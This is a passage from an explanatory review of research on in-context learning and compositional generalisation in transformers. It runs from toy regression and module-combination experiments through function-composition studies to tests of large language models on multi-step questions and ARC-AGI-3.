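Success also required careful preparation of the data. The researchers chose training tasks in sets of four that form rectangles on the grid of (a, b) pairs, and gave every task an equal share of each training batch. With randomly sampled batches, the network could not learn any of the tasks. The 256 training tasks made up about 30% of all possible tasks, so a new pair (a, b) was never very far from the training pairs.

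### Tasks outside the training range

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested transformers on tasks outside the range they were trained on. They returned to linear regression, with ten numbers in w and 50 pairs in each sequence. Every w was a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the training tasks all came from a cap around one pole. A 90° cap covers half the sphere and a 180° cap covers all of it. The test tasks could come from anywhere on the sphere, including the opposite pole.

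With caps smaller than about 120°, the network did well only on tasks inside the cap. With larger caps, it did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks at the opposite pole. Noise in the answers moved the transition to about 135°.

This result is stronger than that of Raventós and colleagues in one respect. A predictor that is optimal for the training range can never give an estimate outside it, so the transformer could solve distant tasks only because it had not become that predictor. The more general solution had a disadvantage when examples were few, because networks trained on small caps then did better inside the cap than ordinary least squares, the standard regression method, which assumes nothing about where w lies.

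However, the network needed a wide range of training tasks. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the unfamiliar region is a small patch around the far pole. In three dimensions the same cap covers only 75%, but the transition happened at about the same angle. Varying the network's depth from two to ten layers did not change that angle either.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the cap and using between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on too few tasks could not solve new ones even inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks solved new ones only inside the cap if it was narrow, but everywhere if it was wide.

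*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion through mathematical analysis. It defines diversity using low-dimensional subspaces, or flat slices through the space of tasks. Under its assumptions, sufficient diversity lets a model solve tasks from regions that have zero probability in training. Diversity also speeds up training, because the model first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns the differences much faster. Experiments with transformers such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, agreed with the theory.

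Other results are less encouraging. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and found that it struggled to learn unfamiliar kinds of function from examples. It behaved as if it were selecting a function of a kind seen in training and adjusting it to fit. Goddard and colleagues themselves cite failures when the inputs x come from a new distribution, when the relation between inputs and answers changes, and when the new w is at right angles to every w in training.

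These findings are compatible because the new tasks in Goddard and colleagues' main experiment are still linear, the inputs have the same distribution, and the same general method solves every task. A transformer that has learned the method can use it anywhere on the sphere, but the method does not help with a task that needs a different one. Willkomm and colleagues' tests of MLC on new function rules follow the same pattern.

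### Why in-context learning can fade

Transformers had lost the ability to learn in context before He and colleagues' six-layer network did. Chan and colleagues had stopped most of their Omniglot training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) continued the same kind of training for up to 50 million steps. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying from the context always worked, yet in-context learning rose to a peak and then gradually disappeared. Training error kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only that would have missed the decline.

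Using more characters, moderately skewing their frequencies or widening the vectors slowed the decline in in-context learning, but adding layers had no consistent effect. The most reliable remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. At the right strength it seemed to stop the decline over the period tested, but the network then did little or no in-weights learning.

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked at what replaces in-context learning. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences of two labelled drawings of characters followed by a query. The network's final strategy was a mixture. It had memorised which label goes with each character, but could use this knowledge only to choose between the labels in the input. If the correct label appeared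 there, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time, even when it was attached to the wrong drawing. If the correct label was missing, the network did barely better than chance.

The mixed strategy competes with in-context learning but also helps it appear. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made very slow progress, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished normal training. The two strategies use nearly the same second layer and differ mainly in what the first layer does. In-context learning is therefore a quick intermediate stage on the way to the slower mixed strategy. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also finds competition in a small two-layer transformer, where three directions of change in the weights support in-context learning and a fourth supports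 memorising.

The researchers reasoned that in-context learning gives way to memorisation because it has to match two different drawings of a character, while the memorised label never varies. So they put an exact copy of the query drawing among the examples, and in-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and a twelve-layer one. This is good evidence for their explanation, which had led them to predict the result.

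Fading and the task-diversity threshold may have a common cause. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied three kinds of task: guessing the mixture of balls in an urn, linear regression, and labelling items. In each, the transformer behaved roughly like a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, so it becomes more complex as tasks are added. The simpler, generalising predictor dominates early in training, when there is too little data to justify the extra complexity. As data accumulate, the memorising predictor's better fit eventually outweighs its complexity. This takes longer with more tasks, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

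A model of this trade-off with three fitted parameters predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It did not use their weights, so it explains when each strategy dominates but not how the network carries it out.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies in-context learning using Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of chains with ten states. A two-layer transformer could either identify the chain and recall its probabilities, or estimate them by counting which states followed which in the input, which is the only one of the two methods that works for a new chain.

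The outcome depended on two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the network memorised without learning to handle new chains well. Between the two, it learned to handle them and later went back to memorising. The ability lasted longer as the number of chains approached the upper threshold, and Gibson and colleagues infer that above this threshold it lasts indefinitely. They attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two mechanisms, and the upper one to a limit on how many chains the network can encode. On this account, fading is a form of overfitting, fitting the training data in ways that do not carry over to new data.

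### From toy tasks to large language models

Natural text has many of the properties that encourage in-context learning in these experiments. Words come in bursts, most are rare, and many have several meanings. Because these properties also delay the fading of in-context learning, Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that they might explain why no one had yet documented fading in large language models. The researchers did not train any large language models, but when they replaced the drawings with word vectors from Meta's LLaMA models, in-context learning still faded.

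The thresholds are harder to carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a huge collection of text into tasks, let alone count them, so nobody can say whether a language model is above or below a threshold measured in regression problems. It is just as difficult to judge whether a task is new to a language model, whereas with a toy model the experimenter can look this up. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) recommends testing whether a model learns a truly novel task or only recovers one from training, and how this depends on the relation between the new task and the training tasks.

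Small networks can also be a poor guide to large ones, since a flaw in a small transformer's in-context learning may disappear with more parameters and richer data. Chan and Dasgupta's team ran their two-feature test on language models, with words for shapes and colours as the features and nonsense words as the labels. A model with 1 billion parameters generalised by similarity, like the small transformers, while one with 70 billion partly followed the rule. The researchers suggest that language has enough rule-like structure for models to learn this, but that only larger ones do.

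Success on a toy task is also limited as evidence of systematicity. A network that solves every linear regression problem has learned a general method, but it has not shown that it can recombine parts, because the hidden weight vector w has no words or phrases to rearrange. Modular arithmetic does require combining examples, but always by the same kind of sum.

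## Small transformers trained on tasks built from shared parts

An experimenter can build tasks from parts that can be recombined, unlike the hidden numbers in a regression task. Each task uses K of M modules, such as functions. A network trains on some combinations and is then tested on the rest. Compositional-ARC used this design on a small scale, combining five kinds of change three at a time.

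When order doesn't matter, the number of combinations is

$$\binom{M}{K}=\frac{M!}{K!\,(M-K)!}$$

Choosing two of six modules gives 15 possible tasks, so a training set can easily include most of them. Choosing six of 16 modules gives 8,008 tasks, and choosing six of 32 gives 906,192. When the number of modules doubles from 16 to 32, a network that learned every combination separately would need about 113 times as much data, while one that learned the modules and how they combine might need only about twice as much.

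### Working out the task and carrying it out

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, used six modules, each a 16×16 table of random numbers. A task mixes two modules in certain amounts, and the mixture supplies the weights of a small network that turns a list of 16 numbers, x, into one answer, y:

$$y=a^{T}\sigma\big(W(z)\,x\big),\qquad W(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m\theta_m$$

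The tables are θ₁ to θ₆. The task code is the set of amounts z₁ to z₆, four of which are zero. The list a is the same for every task. The function σ transforms each number nonlinearly, so the answer for a mixture is not simply the sum of the two modules' answers.

The transformer saw pairs of x and y, as in the linear regression experiments, and had to predict y for a new x. It never received z. Training used 12 of the 15 possible pairs of modules, and testing used the other three (1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6). Each module had therefore occurred in four training pairs, but the test episodes as a whole were out-of-distribution.

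The transformer did fairly well on the training pairs but failed on the held-out ones. To find out why, Kobayashi and colleagues fitted a linear decoder, which uses a weighted sum of the network's internal activations to estimate z, the variable that specifies which modules are in use. They fitted it only on training tasks, but it also recovered z on the held-out tasks. The network therefore contained the information about which modules were in use but could not compute the right answer from it.

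The next model has a bottleneck. Its transformer reads the examples and produces just six numbers, which set the mixture of six learned modules. The mixture supplies the weights of a small network, which computes the answer. The six numbers are therefore the only link between working out the task and carrying it out. This model did generalise to the held-out pairs.

The bottleneck model also failed completely on tasks from a new random network unrelated to the six modules, while the plain transformer had modest success. This suggests that the plain transformer had learned a rough general method for fitting functions, and the bottleneck model had learned the modules.

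The plain transformer failed even though it was expressive enough to solve the tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues show how a simplified transformer could do the whole computation, with one attention head per module and z as the attention scores, so that attention mixes the modules. Training didn't produce this solution, although they tried one to six layers and chose the settings that did best on the held-out pairs. The bottleneck model's success shows that the examples contained enough information. But it had a big advantage because its design copies the formula that generated the tasks, which designers rarely know in advance.

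### More modules and larger networks

Three of the same researchers, Redhardt, Akram and Schug, later reported a more optimistic result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). They mostly trained multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers without attention. Their main tasks used the same kind of mixture, with up to 32 modules and with 16 output numbers instead of one.

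The researchers measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² on held-out combinations rose as they added training tasks or enlarged the network. The number of training tasks needed to reach 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The improvement from larger networks is notable because a larger network can also memorise more.

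Another experiment varied how the network learned which task to perform, on tasks that each combined up to three of 16 modules. R² on new combinations was 1.00 when the input contained the task code or a sentence naming the modules, and 0.95 and 0.98 when it contained a scrambled version of the code. R² was 0.97 when the input contained only examples of the task, so a network with no attention did a form of in-context learning.

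A theorem helps to explain why a general solution might win out over memorising. It applies to multilayer perceptrons that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For modules of bounded size, some network of this type computes every mixture to within an error ε, using a number of neurons of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}+M$$

The proof constructs the network:

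1. The first layer adds up the modules in the amounts given by z. Each entry of the mixed table is a weighted sum of M numbers, and the number of entries stays the same however many modules there are.
2. The next layers multiply each entry by the matching number in x. A ReLU network cannot multiply directly, but uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4, and it can approximate a square with short straight segments. Doubling the number of segments cuts the error to a quarter, which is where the 1/√ε comes from.
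3. The last layers add the products and apply the functions that all tasks share.

The number of neurons therefore grows in proportion to M, whereas the capacity needed to memorise every task separately grows exponentially. But the theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training will find it or how many tasks training needs. Redhardt and colleagues leave open when ordinary training is guaranteed to succeed. The theorem also assumes that z is given, so a network that receives only examples must first infer z.

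### Which combinations training must include

More training data didn't help unless it met two requirements that Redhardt and colleagues list. Every module has to appear somewhere in training (compositional support), and the training combinations have to link the modules, so that no group appears only in isolation from the others (connected support).

A small example shows why the links matter. Suppose each module is a number, and each task adds two of them and squares the result. Modules 1 to 4 have the values 1 to 4. If training pairs module 1 only with 2, and 3 only with 4, the answers are 9 and 49. But modules 3 and 4 would also give 49 if their values were −3 and −4. Modules 1 and 3 together would then give 4 instead of 16. Training on modules 2 and 3 together would rule out one of the two sets of values. Without such a link, the test is unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because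 the data do not determine the answer.

In the experiments, leaving out a module or splitting the modules into two unconnected groups reduced accuracy on new combinations. Making a few modules much more common than the rest did no harm, but making a few very rare did. Kobayashi and colleagues had also found that separating the modules into groups hurt their bottleneck model. They compared two training sets of six pairs, with every module in two pairs. One set linked the six modules in a ring, and the other kept modules 1 to 3 apart from 4 to 6. The bottleneck model did much worse with the separated set, while the plain transformer did about equally badly with both.

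### Why the two results can both hold

The number of training combinations probably accounts for much of the difference between the studies. With only 12 training pairs, a network can learn each pair more or less separately. With hundreds or thousands of combinations, reusing modules is far more efficient. Networks in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments also generalised less well when there were fewer possible tasks. The examples in those experiments were also more informative, since each had 16 output numbers.

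The networks also differed. Redhardt and colleagues gave examples only to multilayer perceptrons. Their transformers needed fewer training tasks than the perceptrons but received the task code directly, so they did not have to infer it. Neither study trained a transformer to infer tasks from examples when there were many modules. That experiment would settle whether scale alone fixes the failure Kobayashi and colleagues found.

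Both studies indicate that having the task code inside a network isn't enough. Redhardt and colleagues found that networks generalised better when a linear decoder could recover the code from their activations, and they proved that any network that solves nearly all tasks must keep the code recoverable in some form. But the code was just as recoverable in Kobayashi and colleagues' failed transformer.

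### Generalising by substitution

A network can exploit many regularities when modules add together smoothly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) removed those regularities in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* to study one way of generalising on its own. An earlier version of the paper called the idea the coverage principle. These experiments include no study examples, so everything the network has learned is in its weights.

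The main task has two steps. A function f₁ turns two tokens into a hidden third token, and a function f₂ combines the hidden token with another input token to give the answer:

$$t=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big)$$

Both functions are random lookup tables, so a learner cannot use shortcuts such as "the order of the inputs doesn't matter". It can still learn that two fragments behave alike. Suppose f₁ turns "a b" and "c d" into the same hidden token. Training includes "a b e" and "c d e", which have the same answer, and "a b g". A learner that treats "a b" and "c d" as interchangeable can then answer "c d g".

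Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they occur in at least k shared contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every context they share. An input is in the k-coverage of the training data if a series of swaps between equivalent fragments turns it into a training input. With k = 1, one shared context is enough, but the matching answers could be a coincidence. With 50 possible answers, two unrelated fragments will agree in a given context about one time in fifty.

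The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with 50 tokens and tested it on new combinations of table entries that had each occurred in training. With 5,000 training examples, every test input was already within 1-coverage. With 10,000, accuracy still depended strongly on how many shared contexts supported each input, and inputs with little support improved only slowly even after very long training. Accuracy became nearly perfect at about 20,000 examples, about four times as many as a learner that trusts a single shared context would need.

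When a test input needed a table entry that had never occurred in training, accuracy stayed at chance. This doesn't count against the transformer, because the entries are random and no model could predict them.

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data this strategy requires. For n tokens, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that generalises within k-coverage needs a number of training examples of order

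$$n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}$$

The exponent relating the amount of data required to the number of tokens is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. The exponent stayed about the same in transformers with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For a task with three steps it was 2.58, but training the network to write out the hidden tokens before the answer reduced it to 1.76.

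On some tasks, transformers fail to learn substitution even with plenty of data. In one, x₂ feeds into f₁ and also directly into f₂, so two fragments with the same hidden token are interchangeable only if they also share x₂. Training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations was not enough for full accuracy, and neither a larger model nor written steps solved the problem. Extremely long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network's activations still represented the hidden token differently for each value of x₂, which shows that it had learned many special cases instead of one general rule.

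These results fit the type-diversity finding in COGS, where the variety of contexts in which a phrase appeared mattered more than the number of examples. However, they set a limit only on learners that rely on substitution. Natural tasks have regularities that random tables lack. For example, the same function may occur at both steps, a kind of reuse that Chang and colleagues name as a separate route to generalisation.

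### Writing out the steps

Intermediate steps made a larger difference in an earlier study. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers to apply up to five functions in a row to a string of six tokens. Each function replaces every token with another according to a one-to-one table. The input specifies which functions to apply, so the network doesn't have to infer the task. At each of the five steps, the choice is between four functions and an identity function that does nothing, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences.

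When the network wrote out the string after each function, training on 30 to 100 function sequences let it handle all 3,125 almost perfectly. When it had to give the final string at once, it failed on new sequences even after training on 2,000. Training on the individual functions alone was not enough in either format.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed order of a transformer's layers. To apply F and then G in a single pass, a transformer must compute G in a later layer than F. If it also has to apply G and then F, it needs another copy of F in a layer after G. A network may therefore have to learn each function several times, in different layers. A network that writes out its steps makes a separate pass for each function, so it can reuse one copy of each.

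The single-pass format succeeded in one case, where each task paired one of 25 token replacements with one of 25 ways of reordering the string. A network trained on 250 of the 625 possible pairs could handle them all. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this worked because replacement changes the tokens and reordering changes their positions, so the two don't interfere.

Writing out steps helped more with some new sequences than with others. In the main experiment, each function could appear in only one of the five places. Allowing any function in any place gives 21⁵ sequences, or about 4.1 million. No training set in the study led to full generalisation across these, although training on 100 sequences with functions out of place brought partial success.

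### Different sequences with the same result

A new sequence of functions is not always a new task, because two sequences can produce the same output for every input in question. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking the letter first and then sorting it, since a single letter is already sorted. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call such sequences composition-equivalent and argue that these overlaps explain much of the apparent success of models that answer in a single pass.

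The researchers made two sets of functions. One contains six random one-to-one letter substitutions, and different sequences of these almost never give the same result. The other contains six ordinary string operations, including sorting, keeping only the vowels, and shifting each letter one place along the alphabet, and many different sequences of these give the same result. The researchers trained small transformers on 80% of the function sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest.

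With the letter replacements, single-pass models got 0% of the new sequences right, even when the sequences had only two functions. Models that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect. Padding the sequences with the identity function made the single-pass models nearly perfect too. With this padding, a test sequence often differed from a training sequence only in the position of the identity function, which does nothing.

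For the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues compared the outputs of sequences on 1,000 random inputs, linked any two sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of those inputs, and treated each linked group as one class. They then controlled the overlap directly by varying the share of test sequences whose class also occurred in training.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of single-pass models |
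|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The 1% threshold is very loose, since two sequences in the same class may disagree on almost every input. With a strict threshold of 95%, accuracy was 84% with supposedly no shared classes. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this accuracy to equivalences that the stricter threshold misses, such as between two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs.

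The classes also tend to differ in the functions that come last. Holding out a whole class may therefore also hold out particular arrangements of functions, so it is hard to separate the effect of equivalence from that of unfamiliar order. The letter replacements give cleaner evidence because their split was random and accuracy was still zero.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that single-pass models fail on sequences that amount to a new function from input to output. Ramesh and colleagues' success with pairs of replacements and reorderings is a counterexample, because no two of the 625 pairs are equivalent. Reordering doesn't change a string of six identical tokens, so the outputs for such strings identify the replacement, and other strings then identify the reordering. The network generalised from 250 pairs to all 625, so equivalence explains many successes of single-pass models but evidently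 not all of them.

The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs. When training included some programs that solve a problem, the model did much better on other programs for the same problem, even after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. It improved only slightly on problems with no programs in the training set. The researchers could not control how these real programs were built, so they do not claim that the programs' equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

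### Functions in unfamiliar positions

Writing out steps protects a model from most of the trouble with new results, but not from functions in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with module coverage, which compares how often each function occurs in each position in training and in the test. For sequences of k functions, the average gap is

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i} q_j(i)\,\ln\frac{q_j(i)}{p_j(i)}$$

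where p_j(i) and q_j(i) are the shares of training and test sequences that have function i in position j. Suppose there are two functions, and sorting comes first in 90% of training sequences but only 50% of test sequences. The gap for that position is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If a function never occurs in some position in training but does so in the test, the gap is infinite. A similar measure compares pairs of neighbouring functions.

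Accuracy fell steadily as the position gap grew, whether or not the models wrote out their steps. Relative position encodings helped the step-by-step models, especially with the letter replacements. Unfamiliar pairs of neighbours reduced accuracy less there, except when the test pairs were entirely absent from training. Part of the decline with the string operations occurred because creating the gap also reduced the number of different training sequences. A control experiment that corrected for this found a smaller but still significant effect of position.

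The written steps do not always produce the answer. With the string operations, models sometimes reached the right final string after writing wrong intermediate ones. With the letter replacements, where there are no equivalences to exploit, the steps and the final answers were right equally often. A correct answer after a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model composed the functions, unless the steps are also right.

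Pruthi and colleagues, like Chang and colleagues, study functions that a network learns in its weights. Their findings therefore do not directly explain in-context failures such as MLC's on f g f, although position and order matter in both settings.

### Joining fragments with an example in the input

A network can also combine facts stored in its weights with an order given in its input. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, set up a chain of letters whose values depend on one another. For instance, B might always be A + 1 and C always B + 2. Training sequences contain only short fragments of the chain, mixed with unrelated letters that have random values. The network is then tested on the whole chain, which never appears in training.

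Without an example in the input, the network almost never produced the right letters in the right order, though it gave the right value for a letter if it received the earlier ones. With an example such as "A=100, B=101, C=103", it could continue "A=105" with "B=106" and "C=108". One example was generally enough, and more sometimes made the network slightly worse.

The fragments had to be at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain, and the network needed at least two layers with two attention heads each to get every chain right. On chains of five letters, such a network got 100% right, while one with a single layer and a single head got 2.2%.

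The example lists the letters in the correct order. The network copies this order and supplies each value from a rule stored in its weights, rather than discovering how the fragments fit together. The combination is still new, since neither the full chain nor an example of it occurred in training.

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on a double exponential in modular arithmetic, a task made from two single exponentials. Some networks learned from examples of the whole task, while others first saw examples of the two single exponentials in the same input. The second group could solve new combinations without any examples of the combined task, and was more robust than the first group when given inputs of the same length.

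In Compositional-ARC, by contrast, examples of single changes were not enough, possibly because they didn't show the order of the changes. In Lee and colleagues' task, the two exponentials always combine in the same way, so the network can store the method of combining them in its weights and needs examples only of the parts. Lee and colleagues also found that networks solved the task in different ways depending on how the examples were arranged, so two networks that both combine the exponentials correctly may do so by different computations.

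## Tests of large language models

Researchers can rarely check what a large language model was trained on, so they test it on tasks that are unlikely to appear in its training data. Some failures on these tests that looked fundamental in 2022 and 2023 had largely disappeared by late 2026, while others remain in a milder form.

### Findings from 2022

Sewon Min and colleagues tested how much language models learn from the labels of the examples in their prompts. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones in classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, accuracy barely fell. The models had already learned such tasks in training, so the examples mainly showed which task to do and what an answer should look like.

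Language models can still use labels when they need them. When Chan and Dasgupta's team used nonsense words as labels, a model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule in its examples, which it could only have done by using those labels.

Ofir Press and colleagues tested whether a model that knows two facts can combine them. They measured what they called the compositionality gap, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as failing a two-step question despite correctly answering both of the single-step questions inside it. Larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 knew many more single facts than smaller ones, but the gap did not shrink.

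### Multiplication, puzzles and lists

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied longer chains of steps in three tasks: multiplying whole numbers, solving logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and with which pet, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing two that are next to each other. In the list 2, 5, 4, −1, the best choice is 2 and 4, which total 6, even though this leaves out 5, the largest number.

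The researchers described each solution as a computation graph, in which the nodes are values and the arrows run from the inputs of each operation to its result. A slightly simplified graph for 7 × 49 has these operations:

1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63.
2. Split 63 into 3, the last digit of the answer, and a carry of 6.
3. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28.
4. Add the carry to get 34.
5. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

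The graph has nine values, including the three digits in the problem. Its reasoning depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. Here that is four operations, because step 3 does not depend on the first two steps. Its average parallelism is the number of values divided by the depth, or 2.25, which is a rough measure of how much a solver has to keep track of at once.

GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy on all three tasks fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew, and tended to be lower when parallelism was higher. Solved examples in the prompt did not change this trend.

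Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step and when they continued training long after accuracy had levelled off.

The models sometimes got part of an answer right by a shortcut. To predict which shortcuts a model would find, the researchers calculated how much some of the input, X, reveals about one part of the answer, Y:

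$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y,X)=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures its uncertainty, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so those two digits leave no uncertainty about it and give a score of 1. A model can therefore learn to end 7 × 49 with a 3 without doing the rest of the multiplication. The models learned this pattern and others, such as guessing the product's first digit from the first digits of the two numbers.

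Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers largely solve compositional tasks by matching pieces of the computation graph to pieces seen in training. They attribute the models' successes partly to training examples that contained the same partial computations. This explanation resembles the coverage principle of Chang and colleagues, which fits well with the drop in the models' accuracy on larger problems.

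They also argued that small errors compound over a long solution. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and the model never goes back to correct a step. They suggested that transformers could be inherently limited on complex problems, but they tested only models from 2022 and 2023.

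### Two-step questions without written steps

A model can answer a two-step question without combining any facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find the year and then the host country, but it could also rely on having seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together many times in training, or guess a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions in which the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in the training data.

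Another way to block shortcuts is to teach the model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes such experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B. After further training, the models failed to combine two invented facts when they had to answer immediately. They could succeed when one of the facts was real.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on questions whose facts are all in the prompt. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model must give the birth year of one of the second group. The tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over chance disappeared when 500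 tokens of unrelated text came before the question. The same models were 99–100% accurate when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly.

Those models had only general pretraining and are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, which made the comparison especially interesting.

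Subramani wrote 24 questions and told the models to answer at once. OpenAI's software interface reported that neither model used any hidden reasoning tokens. Some questions were longer versions of others, including a series that asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain city, and each version described the city less directly:

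| How the question described the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each model attempted the two middle questions 50 times and the others 20 times, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% is much too large for that. Astra can almost certainly give Einstein's birthplace when asked directly, so this is a compositionality gap of the kind Press and colleagues described, but with several more steps.

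Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, while Sol can manage two or three. He says his tests were unsystematic and that Astra may have skipped some steps, though he thinks this is unlikely for most questions. Someone who knew all the facts could answer nearly all the questions within two minutes.

Subramani's explanation is that Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once. In an ordinary transformer, a fact stored in an early layer is out of reach once the computation has moved past that layer. Ramesh and colleagues identified the same problem when they found that a network may need several copies of each function. Reusing the layers would give the model another chance to retrieve the fact. Sebastian Raschka, who has also written about the reports of Astra's design, agrees that such reuse could reduce the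 need for written steps, but points out that making a model larger would do the same. OpenAI says that Astra is simply more intelligent, but Subramani doesn't accept this as an explanation. If he is right about the layers, Astra's results don't show that an ordinary transformer could do as well through training alone.

### Chained mathematics problems

Two-step questions in mathematics add a calculation to each step. For example, the answer to one school problem might be the number of apples in a basket, and the next problem might ask how many baskets of that size fill a truck. Arian Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested models on pairs like this. Eponon and colleagues report that even models specialised in mathematics, which could solve competition problems, failed on pairs of elementary ones.

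Eponon and colleagues argue from this result that the failure comes from the architecture and that more scale will not fix it. But a study of models from 2024 can't establish that for later ones. Subramani cites early indications that Astra can solve, without writing out any steps, competition problems that take people about 30 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that take two or three minutes. He first suspected that the problems were in Astra's training data, so he wrote his own questions, and Astra's success on those made him much less suspicious.

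### Inferring the rules of a game

Compositional-ARC showed models small grids before and after a change, and the older language models that Mondorf and colleagues tested could seldom combine the changes. The original ARC benchmark and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, also use example grids to test whether a model can infer a hidden rule. According to the personal site ddxgz, the best models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 left little room for improvement by the time ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026.

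ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with 135 small games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and then reach it in as few actions as possible. People can solve all the games.

The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In the 160 attempts it reviewed, one common failure was to learn correctly what an action did but form a wrong idea of how the game worked.

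Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two kinds of harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table shows four of the six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

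| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
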